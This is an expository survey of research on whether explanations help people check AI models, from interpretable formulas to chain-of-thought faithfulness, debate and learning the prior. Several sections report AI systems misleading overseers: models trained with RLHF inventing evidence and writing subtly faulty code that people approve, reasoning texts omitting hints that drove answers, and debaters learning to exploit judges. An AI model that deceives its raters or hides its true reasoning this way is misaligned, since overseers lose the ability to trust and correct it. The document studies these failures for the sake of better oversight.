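Researchers can test whether an explanation helps people predict the model's output, notice its errors, or make better decisions. These are different things, though people often treat them as the same. A colleague with a calculator can predict the admissions formula's output for every applicant without knowing which of them it has misjudged. A doctor who notices a model's error on one scan may still do worse overall if she also rejects its correct advice on ten others.

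Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran all three tests in experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw a formula that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one that used eight cues. Two other groups used the same models with the formulas hidden. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two models' rounded predictions were identical for ordinary ones, so any difference between groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

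People who saw the two-cue formula were the best at predicting its output, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-cue model with its formula hidden. In the first experiment, the two groups' final estimates were about equally accurate. Every group with a model did better on ordinary apartments than people without one, but worse than the model alone.

The researchers made up an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms to test whether people noticed errors. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate for this apartment was $700,000 higher than for one with the same floor area and a single bathroom, which was far too high.

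| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting this price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People corrected it less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | People corrected it less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates first | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about the odd layout | People corrected it less without the warning, with no significant difference when they saw it |

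Seeing the formula made people worse at catching a large error, unless something else drew their attention to the apartment. This was probably because they focused on the numbers in the formula and overlooked the apartment's strange layout.

In the first two experiments, people guessed the model's prediction before making their own estimate. Those who could see the formula correctly guessed a high figure, which may have pulled their own estimates up. Those who could not see it seem to have wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, which gave them a lower and better starting point. Experiment 4 left out the guessing step, and people who saw the formula still made worse estimates, so guessing first cannot be the whole explanation.

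In a pilot for the third experiment, people who could see the two-cue formula started, after a few apartments, to make first estimates close to the model's prediction before seeing it, probably because they had learned its prices per bathroom and per square foot. This helps people who have to work without the model, but it is a drawback when they have to check the model, because their estimates are no longer independent of it.

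The formula was useful to the researchers themselves, who could see that it would overprice apartments with too many bathrooms and used this to design the test. Someone who has time to study a formula before anyone uses it can look for cases where it will fail, while someone who first sees it alongside a case has to study the formula and check whether it fails on that case at the same time.

### Length and new concepts

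In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied which features of an explanation make it hard to use. They invented aliens who needed meals or medicines, so that participants could not rely on outside knowledge. The explanations were lists of rules, for example that an alien who is grumpy when it rains should get dairy or vegetables. Participants worked out what the system would recommend, checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or decided whether changing one fact would alter the answer. All three tasks are forms of predicting the model's output. The rules were correct by definition, so they contained no errors about the aliens for participants to notice.

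The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed responses from the 367 who passed the practice questions and met the other criteria. Each extra line of rules added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each extra item in a rule's recommendation added about two seconds. Each new concept (a combination of conditions that recurred in the rules) added about six seconds. Repeating single conditions had no significant effect.

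People were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled out its conditions each time. Chunking relieves working memory when the reader already knows the term, as a mathematician does when citing a lemma, but someone who meets a new name in an explanation has to find the definition and come back. A model's designer who shortens an explanation by inventing terms may therefore make it slower to read.

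None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. An earlier version, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), also found little effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed, so extra difficulty probably showed up as extra time. A loan officer with two minutes for each file can't take longer over a hard explanation, and might make more mistakes or stop reading it. People were also less accurate on questions about changing a fact than on questions about what the system would recommend, yet rejected applicants most often want to know what would have changed the decision.

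### Why explanations can increase agreement with wrong answers

Many early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its answers. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in those studies was nearly always much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 percent of the time alone and 75 percent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87 percent of the time. Anything that made people agree with this AI more often would have raised their accuracy, whether or not they understood the AI.

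Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. People judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, which the researchers had calibrated for the reviews. Others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, and for the LSAT it was a short argument.

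On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 percent of the time. When they also saw highlights supporting that answer, they were right 88 percent of the time, not a significant difference. In all three tasks, no type of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing just the AI's answer and confidence.

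Explanations of the AI's chosen answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy on the beer reviews and the LSAT but raised it on the book reviews, possibly because most people could spot those mistakes themselves. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The AI judged 42 of the 50 beer reviews correctly and 8 incorrectly, so a gain of one percentage point on the 42 offsets a loss of about five points on the 8.

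If the AI wrongly calls a review positive and highlights its opening praise, a reader may stop there and miss the disappointed ending. For the LSAT, one of the researchers wrote an argument for every answer option, so even the AI's wrong recommendations came with supporting arguments. An argument that would look equally convincing for a right or a wrong answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind, but people seem to treat it as evidence.

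Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence for the other answer when the AI was unsure. People then followed the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. On the beer reviews, 70 percent of people rated the AI as helpful when it used this method with highlights chosen by a researcher, compared with 57 percent when it gave only its confidence. A company that chose explanations by such ratings would probably adopt one that does not improve accuracy.

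People tend to read contribution scores as causes. A field experiment reported in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) found that this lets people's existing beliefs affect how confident they are in a prediction. An admissions officer who already distrusts applicants from small colleges may find a model's low rating of one more convincing once she sees "college" among the reasons.

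### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people follow an AI's wrong answers partly because checking them isn't worth the effort. In many earlier experiments, reading the explanation took about as much work as doing the task.

If a correct answer earns someone 50 cents and the AI is wrong one time in five, checking its answer is worth at most 10 cents to her. If she would pay 20 cents to avoid checking, she will accept the answer unchecked. If an explanation makes checking easy enough that she would pay only 3 cents to avoid it, she will check. By the same reasoning, she will stop checking again if the AI improves to one error in 100, because checking is then worth at most half a cent.

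Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations did not change over-reliance on easy mazes. On mazes that took much more effort to solve alone, people who saw an explanation followed fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer. Over-reliance also fell when explanations were easier to check and when correct answers paid more. These results are evidence against the view that explanations always make people less critical of an AI's answers.

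But a path through a maze is unusually good evidence, since anyone can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, think this is why it helped. They argue that an explanation improves individual decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and that whether it describes how the AI reached that answer matters much less. They compare such checking to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check.

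Whether highlighted text lets people check an AI's answer depends on the question. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born and the AI highlights "born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopedia, the highlight is enough to confirm the answer. But a highlighted sentence of praise is not enough to show that a whole review is positive. Similarly, if the AI draws a path through a maze, people can check whether that path leads out, but a path that crosses a wall does not prove that there is no other way out.

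When answers are easy to verify, even a poor AI can be useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who sorts pictures into 1,000 categories with 80 percent accuracy, and an AI that is right only 10 percent of the time. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she can accept those answers and do the rest herself, which raises her accuracy to 82 percent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In 21, people working with an AI and its explanations did not beat whichever of the two did better alone. In three they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence. In the remaining five, the combination beat both, and these are the only results where Fok and Weld judge that the explanation let people verify the answer. However, they classified the explanations after the results were known, and the five tasks also differ from the others in having clear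 answers that a person can recognise.

An explanation may help people spot a wrong answer even if it can't confirm a right one. If a program diagnoses lung cancer and highlights something outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld think such cases are rare, because an AI's reason can be plausible even when its answer is wrong. A bad reason also doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, so a doctor who spots one still has to make the diagnosis herself.

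Their argument implies that explanations can do little to help people check forecasts. Two loan applicants may have identical files, yet one repays and the other defaults. No explanation could have let the lender verify either prediction when deciding on the loans. Admissions and bail decisions are similar. In all these cases, an explanation can at most reveal that the model used a wrong fact or lacked an important one.

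### Readable advice at a fashion company

Most of these experiments used people recruited online for a short task. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) instead studied employees in their ordinary jobs. They worked for Tapestry, which owns the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade, and decided how many of each product to send to each shop. For half the decisions, they had advice from a simple algorithm, a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales. For the other half, the advice came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays.

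The employees followed the simple algorithm less often. Brown reports in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* that they made up stories about why it had produced a surprising figure, and then overruled it. Where the two models performed about equally well, these overrides led to more empty shelves and lower sales. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting". It resembles the illusion of explanatory depth, because being able to read the formula made employees think they understood demand better than they did.

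The experiment can't show that readability alone caused the difference. The machine-learning model used more data, and an employee who knew that the simple average ignored next week's promotion had a fair reason to distrust it. Respected colleagues had also helped develop and test the machine-learning model, and the researchers' interviews suggest that this made people more willing to accept its advice. Still, the result counts against the common assumption that people will follow a model more if they can see how it works.

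Learning how a model's predictions turned out may increase people's trust more than seeing how the model works. *Will We Trust What We Don’t Understand?* reports an experiment in which making a model interpretable did not reliably increase trust, while telling people the outcomes had a larger and more consistent effect.

### Building a model that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that explaining opaque models is likely to prolong bad practices and could do serious harm. She wants designers to build models that people can understand instead, and gives examples from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision.

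An explanation that is simpler than a model must differ from it somewhere, because an exact explanation would be the model itself. If a short set of rules matches a neural network's decisions for 90 percent of applicants, the other 10 percent receive reasons for a decision they did not get. A readable model avoids this problem because applicants see the formula that decided their cases.

Whether readable models are accurate enough is partly a factual question. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) doubts that a high-stakes decision ever needs an opaque model, and complains that most people never try to build a readable one. Dawes's results support that doubt for graduate admissions, where a model with three equally weighted cues outperformed the admissions committee. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' study, a formula with two cues was nearly as accurate as one with eight. But these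 models used a few well-chosen measurements, so their success is weaker evidence about tasks such as reading an X-ray, where the raw data are millions of pixels.

Fok and Weld's argument suggests that an explanation's faithfulness to the model does little for someone deciding a single case. The weights of a large formula are perfectly faithful, but nobody can use them to verify an answer. A made-up justification can be enough if the reader can check it, as when someone guesses the solution to a puzzle and afterwards finds a proof. They also cite studies in which people's decisions were no better with a readable model than with explanations added to an opaque one.

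The apartment experiments are also a problem for Rudin's argument, since seeing the formula made people worse at catching the model's errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the formula until users ask for it, warning them about unusual cases and having them make their own estimate before they see the model's, rather than making models opaque. A readable formula also lets a regulator confirm that a court's model does not use race or a stand-in for it, and lets an applicant find out exactly what would have changed her result. These benefits do not depend on whether the formula improves users' decisions, so Rudin's case seems stronger for people who audit or challenge a model than for those who use it on one case after another.

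*Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy* assumes that readable models can be less accurate and proposes a compromise in which a short list of rules decides the cases it can handle and an opaque model decides the rest. Suppose the rules decide 70 percent of cases and are right in 90 percent of them, while the opaque model is right in 80 percent of the remainder. Overall accuracy is then 87 percent. If the opaque model would have been right in 92 percent of the cases the rules decided, using it for every case would give 88.4 percent. Using the rules therefore lowers accuracy by 1.4 percentage points but gives 70 percent of people exact reasons. The other 30 percent get none, and theirs are probably the difficult cases, in which people are most likely to dispute the result.

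## Checking the arguments a language model gives for its answers

Unlike most opaque models, a language model can write out an argument for its own judgement. Many language models write a step-by-step reasoning text before the answer. It looks like explicit reasoning, with premises that a reader can dispute.

Suppose an admissions officer tells a chatbot that she likes an applicant and asks whether the programme should admit the applicant. The chatbot recommends admission because the applicant has high test scores and two years of research experience, and such students usually do well. Each of these reasons may be true, and together they may make a good argument. But if the chatbot would have recommended anyone the officer said she liked, these reasons did not produce the recommendation, so the argument lacks faithfulness even if it is sound.

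A sound argument is enough to help the officer decide about this applicant, because she can check the scores and experience herself. But she needs a faithful argument to know whether to rely on the chatbot's next recommendation, which might be for a weak applicant she likes.

### How to test each property

A reader can judge whether an argument is sound by checking that its premises are true and that each step follows. This requires no knowledge of the model, and a proof assistant can do it for formal mathematics. It is harder to test whether the argument is faithful, meaning that the model used it to reach the answer, because a model that ignored the argument could have written the same words. Researchers therefore change something, such as a step in the argument, and see how the answer responds.

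Suppose a model has to work out (3 + 4) × 2. It writes "7 × 2" and answers 14. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that correct text like this could be real step-by-step reasoning or an explanation after the fact. To find out, a researcher can replace "7 × 2" with "8 × 2" and let the model continue. If it answers 16, it used the text. If it still answers 14, it either worked from the original problem or corrected the mistake, and this test doesn't show which.

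*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions for a faithful text. The text must help determine the answer, it must include everything in the question that affected the answer, and changing it must change the answer. The chatbot's argument for the applicant fails the second condition because it leaves out the officer's opinion.

Researchers often test for such omissions by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful text should mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models (language models trained to write long reasoning texts) mentioned relying on a hint less than 20 percent of the time. At that rate, a text that doesn't mention a hint is poor evidence that the hint had no effect. If a model mentions a hint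 in 20 percent of the cases where it used one and never otherwise, finding no mention of it lowers a 50 percent probability that the hint mattered to 44 percent.

More encouragingly, *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were much more faithful than models without reasoning training. The study used only one kind of hint and one set of questions, and its results may not apply to newer models.

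### Can readers tell which sentences mattered?

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can see how the parts of a reasoning text influenced each other. They used 15 school maths problems that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, answered correctly. They removed one sentence from a model's text, kept the others, and had the model regenerate a chosen later sentence. The models ran without randomness, so any change in that sentence had to come from the removal. A language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were, and the researchers kept only the clear cases.

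They turned the results into 50 questions for 80 people with university degrees. Each question showed the text up to the chosen sentence and marked four earlier sentences. Removing exactly one of the four changed the chosen sentence, and the question also showed how the chosen sentence would have begun after that removal. Participants picked the influential sentence 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Nobody scored above 48 percent, and those who spent longer on a question were no more likely to get it right.

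Combining the participants' answers helped only a little. The most popular choice was right on 40 percent of the questions. It was right no more often on the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, so agreement was not a sign that they had understood the model.

One problem asked how far James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The chosen sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." One of the four options restated the facts, including the sprint length, but the right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model would have started writing about what to find first.

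A reader looking for reasons will naturally choose the sentence that states the facts, since it is the premise. Removing that sentence probably had no effect because the problem already contained the same facts. A phrase with almost no content can influence what the model writes next more than the premise does, but usually without affecting whether the argument is right. Anyone can check that 3 × 3 × 60 is 540 without knowing why the model mentioned the length of a sprint at that point.

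The experiment is good evidence that people can't tell which sentences in a reasoning text were influential by reading it. Participants scored 21 percent on the Qwen texts, which is worse than guessing, and 38 percent on the DeepSeek texts. They may have followed the logic of the argument, which would lead them to the wrong answer whenever the influential sentence was a filler. The experiment provides little evidence about whether people can check if a reasoning text is sound, because nobody asked the participants to do that.

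Removing one sentence at a time can also miss a sentence's effect. If two sentences state the same fact, removing only one does not change the answer, although removing both might. A sentence may also change the next line without affecting the final answer.

### Which steps changed the answer?

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step in a model's text affected its final answer. They stopped the model after each step and let it finish 50 times from there. If 26 of the 50 attempts started just before a step reach the original answer, and 47 of the 50 started just after it do, that step raised the chance of the answer from 52 to 94 percent.

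Researchers found a step in a model's solution to a geometry problem that affected what the model did next. The model wrote that its error might be in the coordinates of a point, and it then found a wrong sign there. It had written earlier that it might have made an error in setting up the problem, but that step had no effect. Both steps look like routine remarks about checking.

Steps that clearly changed the chance of an answer by more than 10 percentage points were rare, making up about 2 percent of those written by the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, without its longer "thinking" mode. Du and colleagues asked other language models to find these steps by reading the text, and the best scored only a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements.

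Training helped, but mostly for texts that ended in a wrong answer. In those texts, 55 to 60 percent of the steps that each trained model ranked in the top 0.5 percent were actually influential, close to the best achievable figure. In texts with right answers, the share was only 8 to 16 percent, when about 72 percent was achievable. This may be partly because a wrong answer often appears suddenly in the last step, where it is easy to spot. The readers in this experiment were all language models, so people might do better or worse.

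Du and colleagues also used their measure to test how a hint affects a reasoning text. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories about people whom most readers had judged to be in the wrong, sometimes with a hint that the person was not in the wrong. The model answered that the person was not in the wrong 95 percent of the time with the hint and 37 percent of the time without it. The share of texts with at least one influential step fell from 58 percent without the hint to 15 percent with it, so the hint had usually determined the answer before the model wrote any reasons.

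However, a step can be necessary without being influential in this sense. Suppose a model always works out 3 × 3 correctly on its way to the answer 540. Its chance of reaching 540 is already close to 100 percent before it writes that step, so the step's measured effect is close to zero, even though the model might fail if someone stopped it from doing the multiplication. So even if few steps are influential, the others may still be necessary.

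### Text as working notes

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025), written by several of the researchers who tested readers, offers an explanation for these results. It describes a person who must solve a problem on a whiteboard while her memory resets every ten seconds. Between resets, she can read the board, think, and add one word. She writes whatever helps her continue, so she may leave out some calculations and use abbreviations that an onlooker would misread. A language model is in a similar position because the text is the only thing that carries information from one word to the next.

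The paper's main example is a program that produces the series 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, calculating each number from the earlier ones. The program needs the first five numbers to get to 42, but those numbers don't show how it calculated them. Another program could write every number 10 too high, as 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtract 10 at the end. Its answer would be right, but the numbers it wrote along the way would look wrong to anyone reading them.

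This explains how a text can be essential to an answer and still explain it poorly. The example with added tens only shows that hidden codes are possible, not that language models use them in practice. A model that learned to write from human text may well use most words in roughly their ordinary sense.

In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that researchers should assume by default that the reasoning happens in the network's internal states and that the text reports only part of it. In some experiments, researchers could use those states to predict whether an answer would be right before the model had written the relevant steps. In others, replacing the reasoning text with meaningless filler preserved much of the improvement from writing out the reasoning, which suggests that the extra computation mattered more than the words.

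Wang accepts that some tasks are exceptions. If a system passes each written step to a calculator or another program, and its answer depends on the results, the steps help produce the answer. Reasoning texts also seem more useful for catching harmful behaviour that requires a long calculation the model has to write down. So a reader has more reason to trust a text as a record when the model could not have done the task without it.

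### When training rewards convincing answers

Training may make a model's bad arguments harder to recognise, which is a problem even for a reader who only wants a sound argument. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If people approve of wrong answers that look right, this process rewards the first model for producing them.

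Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people judge a model's answers to questions about long stories and to programming problems. For each story question, people had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, and they could read both the story and the model's argument. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) hardly improved the model's accuracy, but people approved its answers more often. On the story questions, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent in one version and from 47 to 70 percent in another. On the programming problems, where people had ten minutes to test each program, the share rose by 18 percentage points.

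The trained model picked out or invented evidence for its wrong answers, and its arguments were consistent but untrue. Its faulty programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests people usually tried.

After training, people accept 65 percent of the wrong answers, up from 41 percent. Suppose they accept 70 percent of the right answers both before and after. Before training, they would be 1.7 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one (70 ÷ 41). Afterwards they would be only about 1.1 times as likely (70 ÷ 65), so their approval would be almost no evidence that an answer is right.

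However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that much of the effect may come from bugs in the training. The program cut the stories so short that they usually lacked the information needed to answer, and the model that predicted the ratings was not given the story. Training could therefore reward little except sounding convincing. When they fixed these problems in one of the experiments, accuracy rose during training, but they did not repeat the part with human judges.

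Wen replied that such training often cuts texts short, and that leaving out the story imitated human raters who have no time to check a long source. The experiment still shows that a model can learn to fool people when nothing in its training distinguishes true arguments from false ones. It is only weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, and it gives little indication of how large the effect would be. Developers who want to avoid the effect need raters who can find the flaws in an argument, and debate is meant to help raters do that.

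### Two models and a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two equally capable AI systems should argue for opposite answers while a person decides which is right. The person may miss a flaw in an expert argument, but the opposing system can win by pointing it out. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

Debate can also make a long argument short enough to check. Suppose a claim depends on ten others, each of these depends on ten more, and each of those on a further ten. That makes 1,000 claims at the bottom, more than most people would want to read. In a debate, the opponent chooses the weakest of the first ten claims, then the weakest of the ten below it, and so on. The judge sees only 30 claims and has to check only one at the bottom. If a good opponent could not find a false claim, the judge has some reason to believe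 the rest.

A debate between two systems can show only whether an argument survives criticism. The winning argument may have nothing to do with how either system reached its answer, so debate tests soundness without addressing faithfulness.

### Experiments with human judges

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, which is correct in half of the cases. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Half of the participants held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical. They could question the advisers and debaters, which were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources.

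Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for several experiments about little-known science and technology. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only funded early research. About half began with a false belief about the topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Each person judged one case debated by copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

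| Experiment | What people saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, in groups that later discussed it | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

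In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, a single adviser often persuaded people whether or not it was right. People who began with the wrong answer switched in 75 percent of the sessions where the adviser argued for the right one, and people who began with the right answer switched in 51 percent of the sessions where it argued for the wrong one. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23 percent of all sessions with an adviser, compared with 9 percent of debates.

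Debate also helped people judge how confident to be. The Brier score measures the average squared gap between a person's confidence and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. It was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after advice from one side. Always answering "50 percent" would score 0.25, which is better than people did after advice from one side.

The 16-point gain in Carro and colleagues' basic debate experiment is less impressive than it looks. With two possible answers, people guessing after the debate would have been right half the time, so about 9 of the 16 points could come from people becoming unsure of their wrong answers. Judging from the percentages, this group had 92 people, and with that many, 57.6 percent accuracy after the debate is not clearly better than guessing or than the 48.8 percent for a single adviser.

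The results from the other groups strengthen the case for debate. In the discussion experiment, 63 percent of about 127 people were right after reading a debate and before discussing it, a result that guessing would rarely produce in a group that size. After discussion, 62 percent were right, so discussion added nothing. Weighted voting did best, probably because more confident people were more likely to be right. Among those who were at least 85 percent confident after a debate, three quarters were right. However, the votes came from a reanalysis of the same answers, so they do not independently confirm the result.

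Earlier results were also mixed, according to Carro and colleagues. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates helped judges in the same situation. That year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues used language models as judges and found no consistent benefit when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate seems to help most when it brings out facts that the judge lacks.

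Replacing the human judge with a weaker language model would be cheaper but riskier. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, though this could be due to chance. Three small open models also became less accurate, one of them significantly.

The debaters in these human experiments were not trained to beat the judges who took part, and the debates were short. A system trained to win for long enough might learn what persuades people instead of what is true, as happened in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which debate training improved a model's mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. They cite another 2026 study in which debate training led to less such exploitation than a standard method that uses feedback from an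 AI.

### Flaws that neither side can find

For debate to work, the honest side must be able to point to the flaw in a bad argument. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a way this can fail, which they called the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater gives an argument with so many steps that neither side can tell which one is wrong, even though the honest debater knows the conclusion is false.

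For example, suppose one debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime. It divides the possible factors into a million ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. The opponent has run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them could take longer than anyone can wait. So the opponent can't tell the judge which of the million claims is false. If the judge picks a range at random, it will almost certainly contain no factor, and the dishonest debater will seem to be right.

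In this case the opponent could show the judge the quick test. Most questions have no such test, and an expert may know from experience that a conclusion is wrong without being able to say where the argument for it fails. The judge also can't just reject every long argument, because some are correct.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a different kind of debate in 2025 to deal with this. One system, the prover, divides its claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true, so it doesn't have to name the false one. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the two repeat the process on that part.

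With the 600-digit number, the estimator can give each range a 99.9999 percent chance of containing no factor. The prover can't refute this without knowing where the factors are. If it disputes a range at random, that range almost certainly contains no factor, so the right figure is 100 percent and the estimator was off by only 0.0001 percentage points. But across a million ranges, doubts of that size are enough to account for a factor somewhere, so the estimator can reject the claim as a whole.

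A dishonest estimator could use the same method against a true claim, because small doubts about the steps of a long argument compound even when every step is true. The proposal therefore requires the honest prover to find a stable argument, one whose conclusion hardly changes when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. A claim supported by several separate kinds of evidence can meet this condition, but a long proof in which every step is essential does not unless its steps are very close to certain. The guarantee that honesty can win is mathematical and applies to idealised players, so it does not show how well people would judge such a debate. It also does not cover true claims that have no stable argument.

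### Learning the prior

Christiano also proposed a more radical idea in 2020, which he called "learning the prior". A computer searches for a written hypothesis, and people then use it to make the judgement themselves, whereas debate helps a person check a judgement that a model has already made.

Suppose a university has the records of a million past students, far more than anyone can read. A program searches for a text z that explains how students' backgrounds relate to their results. People judge how plausible z was before anyone looked at the data, and how probable each student's result would be if z were true. The program looks for the z that gives the highest value of

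prior(z) × likelihood of the data given z

where both numbers come from human judgement. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities for the individual students. Since people can't make a million judgements for every z the program tries, a neural network learns to imitate them from a sample. To assess a new applicant, a person reads the best z and estimates how she would do, or the network predicts what that person would say.

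Faithfulness is less of a problem here than with a reasoning text, because the judgement is based on z. People can also check how well the network imitates them by judging a random sample of applicants themselves. For an unusual applicant, the prediction depends on what people find plausible given z, whereas an ordinary network might extend its patterns to her in ways nobody intended.

The formula scores a hypothesis by multiplying its prior probability by how well it fits the data. Suppose people give a prior probability of 20 percent to the hypothesis that students with better grades do better. A second hypothesis adds that one college inflates its grades, and people give it 2 percent. For each of 100 past students, people would give the actual result a probability of 60 percent under the first hypothesis and 65 percent under the second. The second hypothesis then fits the data (0.65 ÷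 0.60)¹⁰⁰, or about 3,000, times as well. It is one-tenth as plausible, so its score is about 3,000 ÷ 10, or 300, times as high.

The same arithmetic shows why z may become too long to read. With a million students, a detail that improves each probability by one part in 10,000, from 60 percent to 60.006 percent, improves the fit by a factor of more than 10⁴³. The detail would be worth adding to z even if people thought it had only one chance in a trillion of being true. A large network may have learned a huge number of such details, and a z that predicts as well as the network would have to include many of them. People can read z if they limit it to a few pages, but they lose whatever accuracy the omitted details would have added.

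Christiano suggested that a neural network could stand in for a z too long for anyone to write out, and that people could use debate or a similar method to judge it. A person would then need to see only the passages that matter for one applicant. But whether z is plausible as a whole may depend on how thousands of passages fit together, and the debaters might both be unable to find a contradiction spread over that many.

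## Trusting a model for its record instead of its reasons

If a full account of what a model has learned would be too long to read, people can judge the model by how often it has been right instead of by its reasons. Philosophers disagree about whether a good record is enough to justify a belief, but statisticians can say fairly precisely what a record shows.

### Justification without steps

According to the philosopher Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer does not need to know how the process works, or even that it is reliable. On this view, the neonatal nurses who recognised infections had justified beliefs before they could name any cues, provided that they were usually right.

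Goldman compares such a process to an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this theory to computer simulations that are opaque in Humphreys's sense, and call the result computational reliabilism. Unlike Goldman, they expect researchers who call a method reliable to give reasons for saying so, because one faulty part can make everything that depends on it unreliable. For example, Schelling's model of segregation starts from a random distribution, so nobody should trust the results if the program's random-number generator isn't really random. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of checks ends.

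They describe four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- **Verification and validation.** Researchers check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements.
- **Robustness analysis.** They build several different models and see whether all of them give the same result.
- **Past use.** They look at where earlier applications succeeded and failed.
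- **Expert knowledge.** They ask specialists, although Durán and Formanek consider this weak evidence by itself.

Their example of robustness analysis compares two flu simulations, one that represents individual Italians and one that represents travel between populations. If the two agree, the result probably doesn't depend on how either represents people. But the researchers gave both simulations the same starting conditions, so agreement would not reveal a mistake in those conditions.

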